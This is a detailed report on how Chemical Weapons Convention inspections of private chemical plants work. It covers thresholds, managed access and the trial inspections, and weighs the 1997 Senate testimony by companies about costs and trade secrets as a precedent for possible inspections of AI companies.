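# Does treaty inspection of civilian industry harm innovation?

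## What treaty inspectors may do in a private chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons. It came into force in April 1997, and 193 states now belong to it. Member states must destroy any chemical weapons they hold and let international inspectors into private factories to check that nobody is turning ordinary industrial chemicals into weapons. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the treaty.

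Before the inspections began, opponents warned that they would be expensive for companies, expose trade secrets and help foreign rivals. The main American chemical trade association still lobbied for the treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Almost thirty years of inspections now provide evidence to check those warnings. That evidence is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because some proposed international agreements would send inspectors into AI companies and data centres, and the CWC is the fullest test so far of arms-control inspection in commercial industry.

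### Why the treaty reaches into civilian industry

Enforcing a ban on chemical weapons requires monitoring civilian industry as well as armies, because many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses. Specialists call such materials "dual-use". Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas, and Iraq made mustard gas from imported thiodiglycol in the 1980s. If a treaty covered only military sites, a government could make its weapons in a civilian plant such as a dye works.

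The treaty's drafters sorted the chemicals that worried them into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no civilian use, though doctors have treated cancer with one of them, a nitrogen mustard. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with limited commercial use, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and which manufacturers now use to make the polyurethane foam in mattresses.

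A much larger class, the discrete organic chemicals, falls outside the lists. It includes nearly every carbon compound except carbon's oxides and sulphides and the metal carbonates. One example is acetone, the solvent in nail-polish remover. The concern is the plant rather than acetone itself, since equipment that can make one complicated organic chemical can often make another. Compounds that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine get closer attention because nerve agents and mustard gas contain those elements.

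A plant that handles enough of these chemicals files a declaration of its chemicals and activities with its own government, which passes the required data to the OPCW. Plants above a certain size are also open to inspection. Two government guides for companies set out the inspection thresholds and time limits: the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* and the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. The declaration thresholds come from the treaty's Verification Annex.

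| Class | Plant must declare above (per year) | Plant is open to inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | 100 grams | 24 hours | No fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
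| Discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one compound with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The two sides can agree to extend an inspection, and the inspectors get up to 24 hours more to write their report. In its annual report for 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 facilities open to inspection in 80 countries. Most of them, 4,441, were included because they produce discrete organic chemicals that appear on none of the three lists.

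### One inspection, from notice to final report

A routine inspection does not imply suspicion. The OPCW picks sites using software that weighs the risk a plant poses and the date of its last inspection. For Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemical plants, the selection also has a random element. Suppose it selects a British company that makes a discrete organic chemical.

The OPCW notifies the British government, and an official telephones the company at once. The treaty requires at least five days' notice, but in practice the notice has become longer. Spiez Laboratory's *OPCW Industry Inspections* (2025), a set of training slides for Swiss companies, lists at least ten days' notice before the team enters the country. A British firm that blocks access risks prosecution. An American firm may withhold consent, but officials then seek a warrant.

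Two to four inspectors usually come. They are full-time OPCW staff, and according to Spiez Laboratory they need a university degree and industry experience so they can understand what they see. British officials meet them at the airport, check their passports and sealed equipment bags, and stay with them throughout. The escort is normally two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

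At the plant, the company first briefs the inspectors, which may take up to three hours but usually takes about one. The briefing covers the site's history and layout, what the plant makes, and how the company arrived at the figures in its declaration. The inspectors need it because they arrive knowing little about the manufacturing process, which the declaration does not describe. They then propose an inspection plan, which the company and the escorts discuss and agree to.

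The UK National Authority tells companies to expect requests from inspectors to see areas well beyond the production line, including control rooms, pilot plants, disused buildings, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, the first-aid room and the fire station. The last two are relevant because a secret nerve-agent line would need unusual air filtration, detectors and a stock of antidotes. Inspectors may follow the process lines and look at the outside of reaction vessels, but they may not operate any equipment.

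After the tour comes desk work. For a discrete organic chemical plant, inspectors check the total output declared for the previous year. For the scheduled chemicals they do a fuller calculation, a mass balance:

opening stock + amount made + amount bought = amount used + amount sold + waste and losses + closing stock

If the right-hand side is well below the left, some of the chemical is unaccounted for. Inspectors take the figures for each term from production logs, sales invoices, delivery notes and stock counts, going back three years at a Schedule 2 site. Much of this information is commercially sensitive because it can reveal customers and volumes.

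Inspectors occasionally also ask for sampling and analysis, which means testing material from the plant to identify the chemicals present. The OPCW did this in six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024. Plant staff draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the analysis happens on site where possible. If there is no suitable laboratory on or near the site, samples may go to one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. A state cannot refuse sampling outright. Companies worried about sampling early on, and governments tested the risk in trial inspections.

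Within a day of finishing, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings. The company reads the draft, can point out errors or sensitive business information, and has a say in how confidential the document should be. The escorts then check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives and are not taking any papers without the company's consent. A final report usually follows in about two weeks.

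Inspections have no pass mark, and small mismatches between a plant and its declaration are common. In 2024, 108 of the 200 inspections ended with a recommendation to supply further information in declarations. Eleven raised an "issue requiring further attention", such as an undeclared activity. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which means inspectors could not confirm that the plant was clean, because records were missing or someone denied them access. The OPCW recorded none in 2024.

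### How companies can limit what inspectors see

Managed access means negotiated limits on what inspectors see that still let them check compliance. A company can cover equipment, log off computers, black out unrelated lines in a record, or route inspectors away from sensitive areas. It can ask that only one inspector enter a room. It can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet out of many and see only that one.

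The two government guides differ in tone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, offers American companies many protective measures and promises help with all of them. But it leaves each company to identify its own confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other commercial information that it keeps from competitors, and anything the company fails to identify gets no special handling. The British guide tells firms to use managed access sparingly, because routinely covering things up will make inspectors suspicious and prompt more questions. Both pieces of advice are sensible, and together they imply that a company should hide something only when that is worth the extra effort of proving compliance another way.

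For some sites, the state and the OPCW settle these matters in advance in a facility agreement, which sets out how inspections of that site will run. The treaty requires one for Schedule 1 facilities. For Schedule 2 plants, the state and the OPCW can agree not to have one, and for the remaining plants they make one only if the state requests it.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs and its staff to sign secrecy agreements. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annex has the same legal force as the main articles. National law can add to these rules. In Britain, for example, unauthorised disclosure of information that officials obtain under the Chemical Weapons Act is generally a crime.

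A challenge inspection is much harsher than a routine one. Any member state that suspects another of cheating can request one at any site, declared or not. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and a larger team may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The main check on these requests is the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, which can stop a frivolous or abusive request if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Critics of the treaty had good reason to study this provision, since it could in principle bring foreign inspectors into a company that had never handled a listed chemical. But no state has ever used it, according to the UK National Authority, and the OPCW received no request in 2024. Britain and some other states have held practice runs. Everything known about how real CWC inspections affect companies therefore comes from routine ones.

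### How many inspections take place

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at plants making discrete organic chemicals. The term "industry" is slightly inaccurate, because some Schedule 1 facilities belong to governments, such as Britain's at Porton Down.

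The OPCW carried out 241 inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, and then rose to 200. The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but its Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security in several countries might prevent it from finishing the 2026 programme.

OPCW (2015) announced its 3,000th industry inspection on 21 August 2015. Adding the counts for 2016 to 2025 gives a total of 4,882 by the end of 2025. The true total is somewhat higher because this sum omits inspections from the last months of 2015.

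Most of the five thousand plants are rarely inspected. In 2024 the OPCW inspected about 3% of the inspectable plants making discrete organic chemicals. At that rate an average plant would wait some thirty years between visits. Schedule 2 sites are inspected far more often. The OPCW inspected 18% of them in 2024, and British ones have had a visit every three or four years.

### What harm to innovation would look like

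Inspection harms innovation if companies develop fewer new products and production methods, or develop them later, than they would have without inspectors. That comparison is hard to make. For example, the number of British organisations declaring production of discrete organic chemicals fell from 132 in 1997 to 66 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Inspection may have contributed, but the OPCW inspected such British sites only 93 times in those 29 years, and energy prices, mergers or foreign competition could equally explain the decline. To attribute it to inspection, one would need to know what happened to similar plants that inspectors did not visit.

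Judging the inspections alone would also mean setting aside the treaty's other demands, such as data reporting and trade limits. The British government contacts about 350 organisations a year for data, but only three industry inspections took place in Britain in 2025, so most of the affected organisations fill in forms and never meet an inspector. (Britain asks for more data than the treaty does, including figures for even tiny quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.) According to the US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members and must obtain end-use certificates before selling Schedule 3 chemicals to them. A company that says "the CWC costs us money" may mean the paperwork or a lost export order, neither of which would go away if the inspections stopped.

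That leaves five ways inspection itself could do harm: direct cost, leaked secrets, interrupted production, investment that companies delay out of fear, and a burden that falls harder on small firms or on some countries.

Direct cost is the easiest to check because American companies must report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security within 90 days. Staff prepare the briefing, find records and accompany the inspectors, and lawyers may want to review everything. If these costs harmed innovation, they would be large relative to a plant's research budget, and larger where inspections last longer. For scale, the OPCW spent about 8 inspector-days on each discrete organic chemical inspection in 2024 and about 18 on each Schedule 2 inspection. A single visit would have to be extremely expensive to slow research at a plant inspected once in thirty years.

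A single leak of a trade secret can be enough to harm a company. An inspector with industrial experience who walks along a process line might learn a temperature, a catalyst supplier or an equipment layout that took the company years to work out. If this happened, one would expect to find complaints to the OPCW, lawsuits, disciplinary cases, or a rival introducing a similar process soon after a visit. Companies might also keep their newest processes away from declared sites. But a skilful theft leaves few traces, and a company that discovers one may prefer to keep quiet. A lack of reported harm is therefore weaker evidence about leaks than about costs.

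Inspectors could interrupt production without meaning to. A plant might delay a batch so that they can see a vessel safely, or halt a line to cover something from view. Chemical plants log their output closely, so a real effect would appear as idle hours, spoiled batches or late deliveries around the dates of inspections. The American cost reports also include a question about this. For innovation, interruptions in pilot plants and research laboratories matter most, and these might not appear in a plant's ordinary output figures.

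Fear of inspection is harder to measure because it could harm innovation at plants that are never inspected. A company might drop a promising product because it requires a Schedule 2 ingredient, or build a new plant just small enough to avoid inspection. The Schedule 3 thresholds offer a way to test this, because a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year but can be inspected only above 200. If companies are avoiding inspection, an unusual number of plants should report output just under 200 tonnes. A cluster just under 30 tonnes is what we should see if they are avoiding the paperwork. The test cannot separate the two motives for most discrete organic chemicals, because both duties begin at 200 tonnes. Another test is whether research spending fell after 1997 in the parts of the chemical industry the treaty covers but not in comparable industries outside it.

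Any of these burdens may also fall unevenly. A briefing takes about as long to prepare in a firm of forty people as in one of forty thousand, so small firms should have higher costs per employee or per tonne and be more likely to give up declarable products. The treaty itself also creates some unevenness between countries. It caps inspections of Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemical sites, combined, at three plus 5% of a country's declared sites, or at 20 a year, whichever is lower. Once a country has more than 340 such sites, the cap stops rising, and each additional site lowers the chance that any other will be inspected. India received the full 20 in both 2014 and 2017, and its National Authority had counted 393 inspections of all classes by November 2024. If such differences matter commercially, chemical companies in heavily inspected countries should lose ground to rivals in lightly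 inspected ones, after allowing for wages, energy prices and other influences on the chemical trade.

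## What chemical companies told lawmakers before inspections began

In April 1997, before any OPCW inspector had entered a factory, the United States Senate had to decide whether to join the CWC. Chemical companies and their trade associations told senators what they thought would happen. Their testimony shows what companies expected and wanted, not what inspections actually did. Some companies estimated in dollars the harm they feared, and later evidence can be used to check those figures. Companies that disliked regulation had reason to overstate the cost, and associations that wanted the treaty ratified had reason to understate it.

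### How the main trade association changed its view on secrets

The Chemical Manufacturers Association had a little over 190 member companies. They owned more than 90% of America's capacity to make basic chemicals, according to a White House fact sheet, *Industry, business support CWC*. The association had supported a treaty since the 1980s, although it expected inspections to do some harm. In January 1989 Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who helped lead its work on the subject, told a scientific meeting that many members had already accepted that a good treaty meant "significant losses of information that we consider confidential".

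Eight years later Jesse Helms, the Republican senator who led the opposition to the treaty, read this remark to Fred Webber, the association's president, and asked whether it was still the association's position. Webber said it was not, explaining that Carpenter had spoken while governments were still negotiating and now strongly supported the finished text. The exchange is in the transcript of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

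In between, industry representatives helped write the rules for inspections and for confidential business information. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1996) noted that the treaty also requires the OPCW's staff to avoid undue intrusion into a country's chemical industry. The association ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants and tested the draft declaration forms.

Webber singled out two protections: facility agreements, which companies would help to negotiate, and personal liability for inspectors who disclose secrets. The second was weaker than he suggested, because inspectors have legal immunity. The Confidentiality Annex allows the OPCW's Director-General to waive that immunity for serious breaches but does not require it. Opponents understated this protection. The magazine publisher Steve Forbes quoted a letter in which Robert Bork, a former judge, wrote that inspectors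 would face no punishment for stealing trade secrets.

Industry had also won limits on which companies the treaty would cover. The treaty exempts plants that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons from declarations. It also exempts makers of polymers such as plastics, crude oil refiners, and brewers and others who make chemicals by biological processes. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, credited the industry with helping to secure these exemptions and the high thresholds.

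Official estimates of how many American sites or companies the treaty would affect fell from more than 11,200 in 1993 to 6,300 in October 1994, 3,000 in May 1996 and about 2,000 by the time of the hearing. Helms suspected the administration of shrinking the number to calm senators, and he pointed out that only 668 facilities had told the government they expected new obligations. The administration replied that many plants had turned out to be below the thresholds and that the exemptions would exclude whole industries. Of the 2,000, about 1,800 would only have to report a range of output for discrete organic chemicals, without naming the chemicals.

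The association may have changed its view because negotiators found ways to check a plant without exposing its secrets, or because industry obtained gentler inspections. Carpenter had said that a *good* treaty meant losses, and by that reasoning smaller losses could mean a weaker treaty. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1993 that some trade-off between verification and secrecy was unavoidable, though companies could reduce the risk by preparing. Both explanations seem partly right. Managed access protects secrets, but the cap of 20 inspections a year on Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemical sites reduces the amount of checking, as did a rule that inspections of discrete organic chemical plants would not begin for three years.

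Other associations joined the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Business backs the CWC* quotes letters to the Senate from three of them:

- the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small businesses;
- the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represented drug companies and later opposed similar inspections for biological weapons;
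- the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which spoke for more than 650 companies and affiliated bodies.

The White House chose these quotations to win votes, and an association's letter is weak evidence of how many of its members had studied the treaty. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that most of the companies likely to be affected knew nothing of the treaty's implications. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave senators some evidence for this. She said she had warned a Californian biotechnology firm that it could face a challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere. Its lawyer replied that nobody would want to inspect a company that did not manufacture chemicals.

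### What companies forecast at the hearing of 15 April 1997

Helms opened the hearing by saying its purpose was to discuss the treaty's "destructive effects" on American business, and most of his witnesses opposed ratification. Two companies testified in person. Two more sent letters, which Bailey read aloud before testifying herself that chemical samples could reveal secrets. Before the hearing, Spring (1996) had offered a national total in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

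| Who made the forecast | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dixie Chemical | Up to about $50,000 | One inspection |
| Sterling Chemicals | At least $200,000 to $300,000 | Preparing for and completing one inspection |
| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock | Up to $500,000 a year | Compliance at three oil refineries, not counting inspections |
| US Business and Industrial Council | $10,000 to $500,000 | Inspections, per company |
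| Spring | Up to $200 million a year | Direct cost to all American business |

Ralph Johnson, Dixie's vice president for environmental affairs, based the company's figure on the cost of inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency. He admitted that it was imperfect but said it was not "a total guess". It had the clearest basis of all the forecasts and matched the top of the $10,000 to $50,000 range per visit that Ultramar's letter attributed to OTA.

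Robert Roten, Sterling's chief executive, did not explain how the company had reached its much higher figure, which left out the cost of testing duplicate samples and checking instruments. He wrote that Sterling had cut its staff to stay competitive and did not have enough people left to meet the treaty's demands. He also worried that environmental and safety regulators among the American officials accompanying the inspectors might use the visit to look for violations of their own rules.

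Webber was surprised to hear this letter. The day before, Sterling's vice chairman, Virgil Waggoner, had signed the association's letter of support, along with about forty other executives from companies such as Dow, DuPont and Bayer. The letters do not strictly contradict each other. Roten supported a ban on chemical weapons and never asked the Senate to reject the treaty, and the association's letter said the benefits far outweighed the costs, which could still be high. Even so, senators who had seen only one of the letters would have badly misjudged what Sterling's leaders thought.

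Ultramar's forecast of $500,000 a year was the weakest, because it reflected the company's confusion about the treaty more than the burden of complying. Paul Eisman, who ran its refining business, wrote that the company believed it would have to report seven chemicals: chlorine, sulphur, hydrogen, hydrogen chloride, sulphuric acid, ammonia and sodium hydroxide. None of them is on the treaty's three lists, and none contains carbon, so they cannot be discrete organic chemicals either. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee the inspections, testified that refining sulphur-containing crude oil was exempt. Eisman conceded in the same letter that Ultramar did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

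Spring put the possible direct cost to business at $200 million a year and said indirect costs could run into billions. But a group of former officials who wrote to the Senate that same week gave the same $200 million as the cost to taxpayers, as did the National Center for Public Policy Research the following spring. Kevin Kearns, president of the US Business and Industrial Council, told the hearing that companies and taxpayers together would pay $50 million to $200 million. The same sum cannot be the cost to business, to taxpayers, and to both combined, and none of these critics showed how they had calculated it.

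### Why specialty makers said they had more to lose

Johnson told senators that the declaration would not be unduly burdensome, and he did not think cost was the main problem. His company, Dixie, employed about 200 people in Texas and made no scheduled chemicals, but it would have to declare discrete organic chemicals and could then be inspected. He thought it "highly probable" that Dixie would lose confidential business information as a result.

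His argument was based on a difference between two kinds of chemical business. Commodity makers produce huge volumes of substances such as ethylene in plants that run continuously and make one product. Anyone can license the technology, and much of it is published. A producer's success depends on the size of its plant, how much of the plant's capacity it uses, how close it is to customers and how little it pays for raw materials. An inspector who learned the operating temperature of an ethylene plant would have learned little that a rival could not find elsewhere.

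A specialty maker like Dixie might produce only a few thousand pounds of a chemical a year, or at most a few million. It makes several products in the same equipment, in successive batches. It develops each process itself and does not license it. According to Johnson, an inspector who watched a reactor would learn the pressure, temperature, catalyst, ingredients, reaction time and purification method, and Dixie would permanently lose its advantage in that product.

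Biden called this a legitimate concern and asked Reinsch whether Dixie could shut down a sensitive process while the inspectors were there. Reinsch answered that the Commerce Department would ask the company what it wanted to keep hidden, then negotiate a facility agreement that put those areas and procedures off limits. Dixie only had to prove that it was not making a Schedule 1 chemical.

This answer deals with much of Johnson's fear, because inspectors can confirm that a product is not a nerve agent without seeing its recipe. But stopping a batch costs money, and multipurpose equipment like Dixie's most concerned the treaty's designers. The companies with the most valuable processes may therefore find it hardest to satisfy inspectors without showing them something. Fear of losing secrets also did not follow Johnson's dividing line exactly. Sterling, which mainly made bulk petrochemicals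 such as styrene, told senators that it too could not accept foreign inspectors having nearly unlimited access to its process data.

Biden also assured Johnson that Dixie was very unlikely to be inspected. There would be at most 20 inspections a year among roughly 1,900 companies, so the chance was about 1% a year, which Biden compared to winning the lottery. Johnson asked whether the OPCW could raise the limit of 20 later. Biden did not know, but he wrote to Johnson in May that member states could raise it in theory, and that the US government would oppose the change and thought it highly unlikely. The limit has not changed since.

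### A factory expansion that the treaty did not cover

Wayne Spears owned a company with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings and valves. He told the committee that he planned to add half a million square feet of manufacturing space and hire 200 to 300 people, but that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until he knew what the treaty would do to his business. He guarded his methods so closely that he did not let even his machinery suppliers into his plants.

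After Spears had left the room, Biden announced that Spears's company would never be inspected and was "not even in the game". Biden was right about routine inspections, because the company used chemicals such as acetone but did not produce them, and making plastics was exempt. But Spears's written statement was mainly about challenge inspections, from which no site is exempt, so Biden overstated the point. The risk of a challenge inspection was real but turned out to be tiny.

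Spears's testimony comes closest to describing how fear of inspections could harm innovation. He said he was delaying investment because of inspections that he would almost certainly never face. His statement is weak evidence that the treaty deterred investment, since he was urging senators to reject it and also blamed the administration and regulation in general. But it shows how uncertainty could do damage even if inspections were harmless. Spears had not known whether the treaty applied to him, and had heard about it from an Idaho senator who warned that it might. Reinsch promised that companies could ask the Commerce Department whether the treaty covered their chemicals, and a prompt answer would have removed most of the problem for a firm like Spears's.

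### Whether the treaty favoured large companies

Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a large drug company, gave the best-known version of the small-business argument. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 8 April 1997 that big companies have the staff, money and Washington lobbyists to deal with regulators but small and medium-sized firms do not, so regulation acts as a "barrier to entry" that protects established companies from new competitors. He was therefore not surprised that large companies were untroubled by the treaty. Forbes took up the argument a week later, pointing out that new competitors had appeared when the government deregulated airlines, telephones and railways.

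Part of this is hard to dispute, since the work of reading the rules and preparing for a visit does not shrink in proportion to the company's size. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a briefing by the Senate's Republican Policy Committee, reported that the Commerce Department estimated the forms would take 2.5 to 9 hours per chemical. Kearns, whose council represented mostly family-owned manufacturers, answered that filling in the form was the easy part. A firm might spend hundreds of hours finding out whether it handled any of the chemicals, particularly when a mistake could bring a fine of up to $50,000.

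The claim that big companies supported the treaty because it would burden their small rivals does not fit the facts well. The industry helped obtain high thresholds and many exemptions, whereas a company that wanted to keep out competitors would have lobbied for the opposite. The most demanding obligations fell on about 140 companies, many of them members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, while most smaller producers only had to file a short form. About a third of the association's members had annual sales below $100 million. The specialty-chemical association, whose members were mostly small, also supported ratification.

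Each side also claimed to speak for small business in general. The White House quoted an official of the National Federation of Independent Business, who denied that the federation opposed the treaty and said that its members would not be affected. Kearns replied that most members were businesses such as lunch counters and insurance agencies, which do not handle chemicals. He was right that their indifference proved little about how the treaty would affect small manufacturers.

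A company's products explain the disagreement better than its size does. Dixie was small and Ultramar was large, but both objected, and both expected no commercial benefit from the treaty. Many of the large chemical companies did expect to benefit, because of the treaty's trade rules.

### How much the association stood to gain from trade

The treaty penalises countries that stay outside it. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, members and non-members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with each other after 28 April 2000. Enough other countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 29 April 1997 whatever the Senate decided. If the United States stayed out, American companies would avoid inspections but lose some export customers to competitors in countries that had joined.

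The association's estimate of this loss changed during the debate. In late 1996 it warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in export sales. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reported that an association executive repeated the figure in a speech on 6 March 1997. Four days later the association put the upper limit for exports at $227 million, which the RPC calculated was about 0.38% of American chemical exports. Up to $426 million of imports were also at risk.

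When Helms challenged Webber about the discrepancy, Webber conceded that the original claim needed correcting because the estimate of $500 million to $600 million covered imports as well as exports. A White House sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, had presented it as $600 million a year in sales. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, spoke more cautiously of hundreds of millions of dollars.

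Even $227 million may have been too high for the first few years. Helms said that more than half of the association's new figure came from one pesticide, amiton, which American companies sold mainly to countries that had not ratified the treaty. Those sales could have continued if the United States had also stayed out, because the ban applied only to trade between members and non-members. Webber did not have the numbers and promised an analysis, which was not available when the committee printed its record. In the longer run, staying out would have left American companies with almost no one to sell amiton to, because nearly every country has now joined the treaty.

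Webber feared a wider loss, because Germany had announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members and other countries might follow, putting part of America's $61 billion in annual chemical exports at risk. Helms doubted that Europeans would put up barriers against their own subsidiaries, as foreign owners controlled nearly 30% of the association's members. The RPC added that American producers could replace the lost imports themselves and might even come out ahead. But this would have raised costs for the companies that bought the imports, which were presumably cheaper or better than the American products.

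The association's lobbying for the treaty does not show that companies expected inspections to be cheap. Reinsch expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial plants a year. Even if every one cost $300,000, the top of Sterling's range, the total would be $12 million. The $227 million in lost exports is sales rather than profit, but at a 10% margin the lost profit would still be almost twice the cost of the inspections. An executive could therefore have fully believed Sterling's forecast and still wanted the treaty.

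The heads of Dow and DuPont's chemical businesses probably thought their most valuable information was safe when they endorsed the treaty. A company would be foolish to give up the process behind a leading product to protect a fraction of a percent of the industry's exports. The same inference does not work for Dixie, which made no Schedule 2 chemicals. It would share the risk of inspection but had no sales to protect from the trade ban.

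Opponents suggested a less respectable motive, and Spring wrote that the association might be hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told the committee that such remarks outraged him and pointed to the industry's long support for export controls. The suspicion that companies wanted looser controls had some basis. Carpenter had told the same committee that an effective treaty could liberalise export rules for the industry's products, and Webber admitted under questioning that the association had signed a coalition letter supporting a bill to reduce export controls. He insisted that it had never wanted to drop controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons. This evidence does not show that anyone wanted to supply Iran, which was already under an American embargo.

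The association had backed a treaty for about a decade before it published the $600 million estimate, so the trade penalty also cannot explain why its support began. Its members made products that other people could turn into weapons, and Webber said this gave them a special responsibility to prevent misuse. They also had an obvious interest in not being linked to poison gas. The trade penalty more plausibly explains why the association lobbied so hard in the final months.

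### What the associations have asked for since

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The Chemical Manufacturers Association continued to support the treaty after becoming the American Chemistry Council. The council's president, Cal Dooley, spoke at the treaty's annual conference in 2016 for the International Council of Chemical Associations, whose members include the American council and its European counterpart, Cefic. In *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Dooley thanked governments for consulting the industry regularly and for giving it a standing invitation to address the conference.

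Sampling had alarmed critics in 1997, but companies later gained some experience of it. The OPCW announced an eighteen-month trial of sampling and analysis at Schedule 2 sites, starting in July 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, explained that the government had added provisions on sample analysis to its rules that April. Sampling has remained uncommon.

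The industry has since also complained about how sites are chosen. ICCA (2023), the international council, told a conference reviewing the treaty that the current method leads to too many repeat inspections at plants that have already performed well. It asked governments to favour countries that had not hosted an inspection for a long time. The request suggests that companies still find inspections enough of a nuisance to want fewer of them. The change would benefit the council's members in heavily inspected countries, but it also has some merit as arms control, because a country that goes years without an inspection has had little outside check on its declarations.

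If a good record reliably kept inspectors away, a company or government that wanted to cheat could pass one or two inspections and then expect to be left alone. Choosing most sites partly at random guards against this, but it also means that some well-run factories will always be inspected again sooner than they would like.

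## What trial inspections revealed about cost and secrecy

While diplomats were still drafting the CWC, governments rehearsed its inspections at working plants. These trial inspections are the closest thing to experiments on how inspection affects a company, because officials could choose a plant, apply the draft rules and record what happened. According to OTA, countries had run more than 200 of them at government and industrial sites by August 1993. The United States had run seven, two of which were only simulations.

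*Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported that governments wanted to use the trials to practise inspection techniques and get private companies used to official visits. Measuring harm to companies was not the main purpose. Six countries, including the Soviet Union and Brazil, had recently held trials. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, also received reports from Egypt and France.

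The first three American trials took place at commercial plants:

| Plant | Date | Relevant product | Type of inspection rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akzo, Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia | February 1989 | Dimethyl methylphosphonate (Schedule 2) | Routine |
| Alcolac, Baltimore, Maryland | March 1990 | Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) | Routine |
| Monsanto, Luling, Louisiana | September 1990 | A herbicide containing phosphorus | Challenge, with managed access |

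### What the first American trial cost the company

Officials from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency spent three days at Akzo's plant. The plant's product has commercial uses, but a weapons maker could turn it into nerve agent. Akzo reported that preparing for the visit, including use of its own laboratory, took 100 staff hours and cost $10,000.

Industry representatives told OTA that they doubted this figure because the trial had assumed procedures that real inspections with foreign inspectors would probably not follow. Akzo's visitors were American officials, and a company has more reason to cover equipment and check records in advance when its visitors might have links to a foreign competitor.

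The other trials had the same weakness. Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, reviewed more than 40 of them for the agency and noted that only citizens of the country running a trial had taken part. An international team would need interpreters and more detailed procedures. (Soviet delegations did visit two American commercial plants, one belonging to Akzo and one to DuPont, but under a separate agreement between the two governments.)

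Nobody yet knew how large a real inspection would be, either. Ross and colleagues found that cost estimates for the same Schedule 2 plant assumed anything from three inspectors for three days to ten inspectors for five days, or 9 to 50 inspector-days. Real inspections have been towards the lower end of that range, at about 18 inspector-days in 2024.

The US Defense Department's estimates were far higher than Akzo's figure, at $200,000 to $500,000 for a large, complicated site with secret or highly proprietary work, such as making materials for stealth aircraft. OTA suspected that this was too high because a site would buy some things, such as covers for equipment, only once, and its staff would get faster with practice. The department had also probably assumed that too many people would be involved.

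Preparing a weapons site for inspection can cost far more than preparing an ordinary chemical plant, which has much less to hide. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that preparing the Savannah River Plant, a government nuclear site, for a Russian visit had cost about $400,000. A chemical plant's costs would approach that level only if it stopped or moved production to protect a secret, which OTA expected to be rare. Sterling Chemicals' forecast of $200,000 to $300,000 was therefore closer to the cost of preparing a weapons site. American companies later reported an average cost of about $24,000 for real inspections, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Akzo's figure was therefore too low, even allowing for inflation, but much closer than the Pentagon's.

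### How two plants kept their secrets during routine inspections

At Alcolac, officials rehearsed every step for a Schedule 2 plant: the declaration, a first visit, the drafting of a facility agreement and a routine inspection. The company installed a locked container on the site for sensitive documents that inspectors would need again on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report but, OTA reported, no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or operating procedures. This arrangement protects documents well, but inspectors can still remember what they read.

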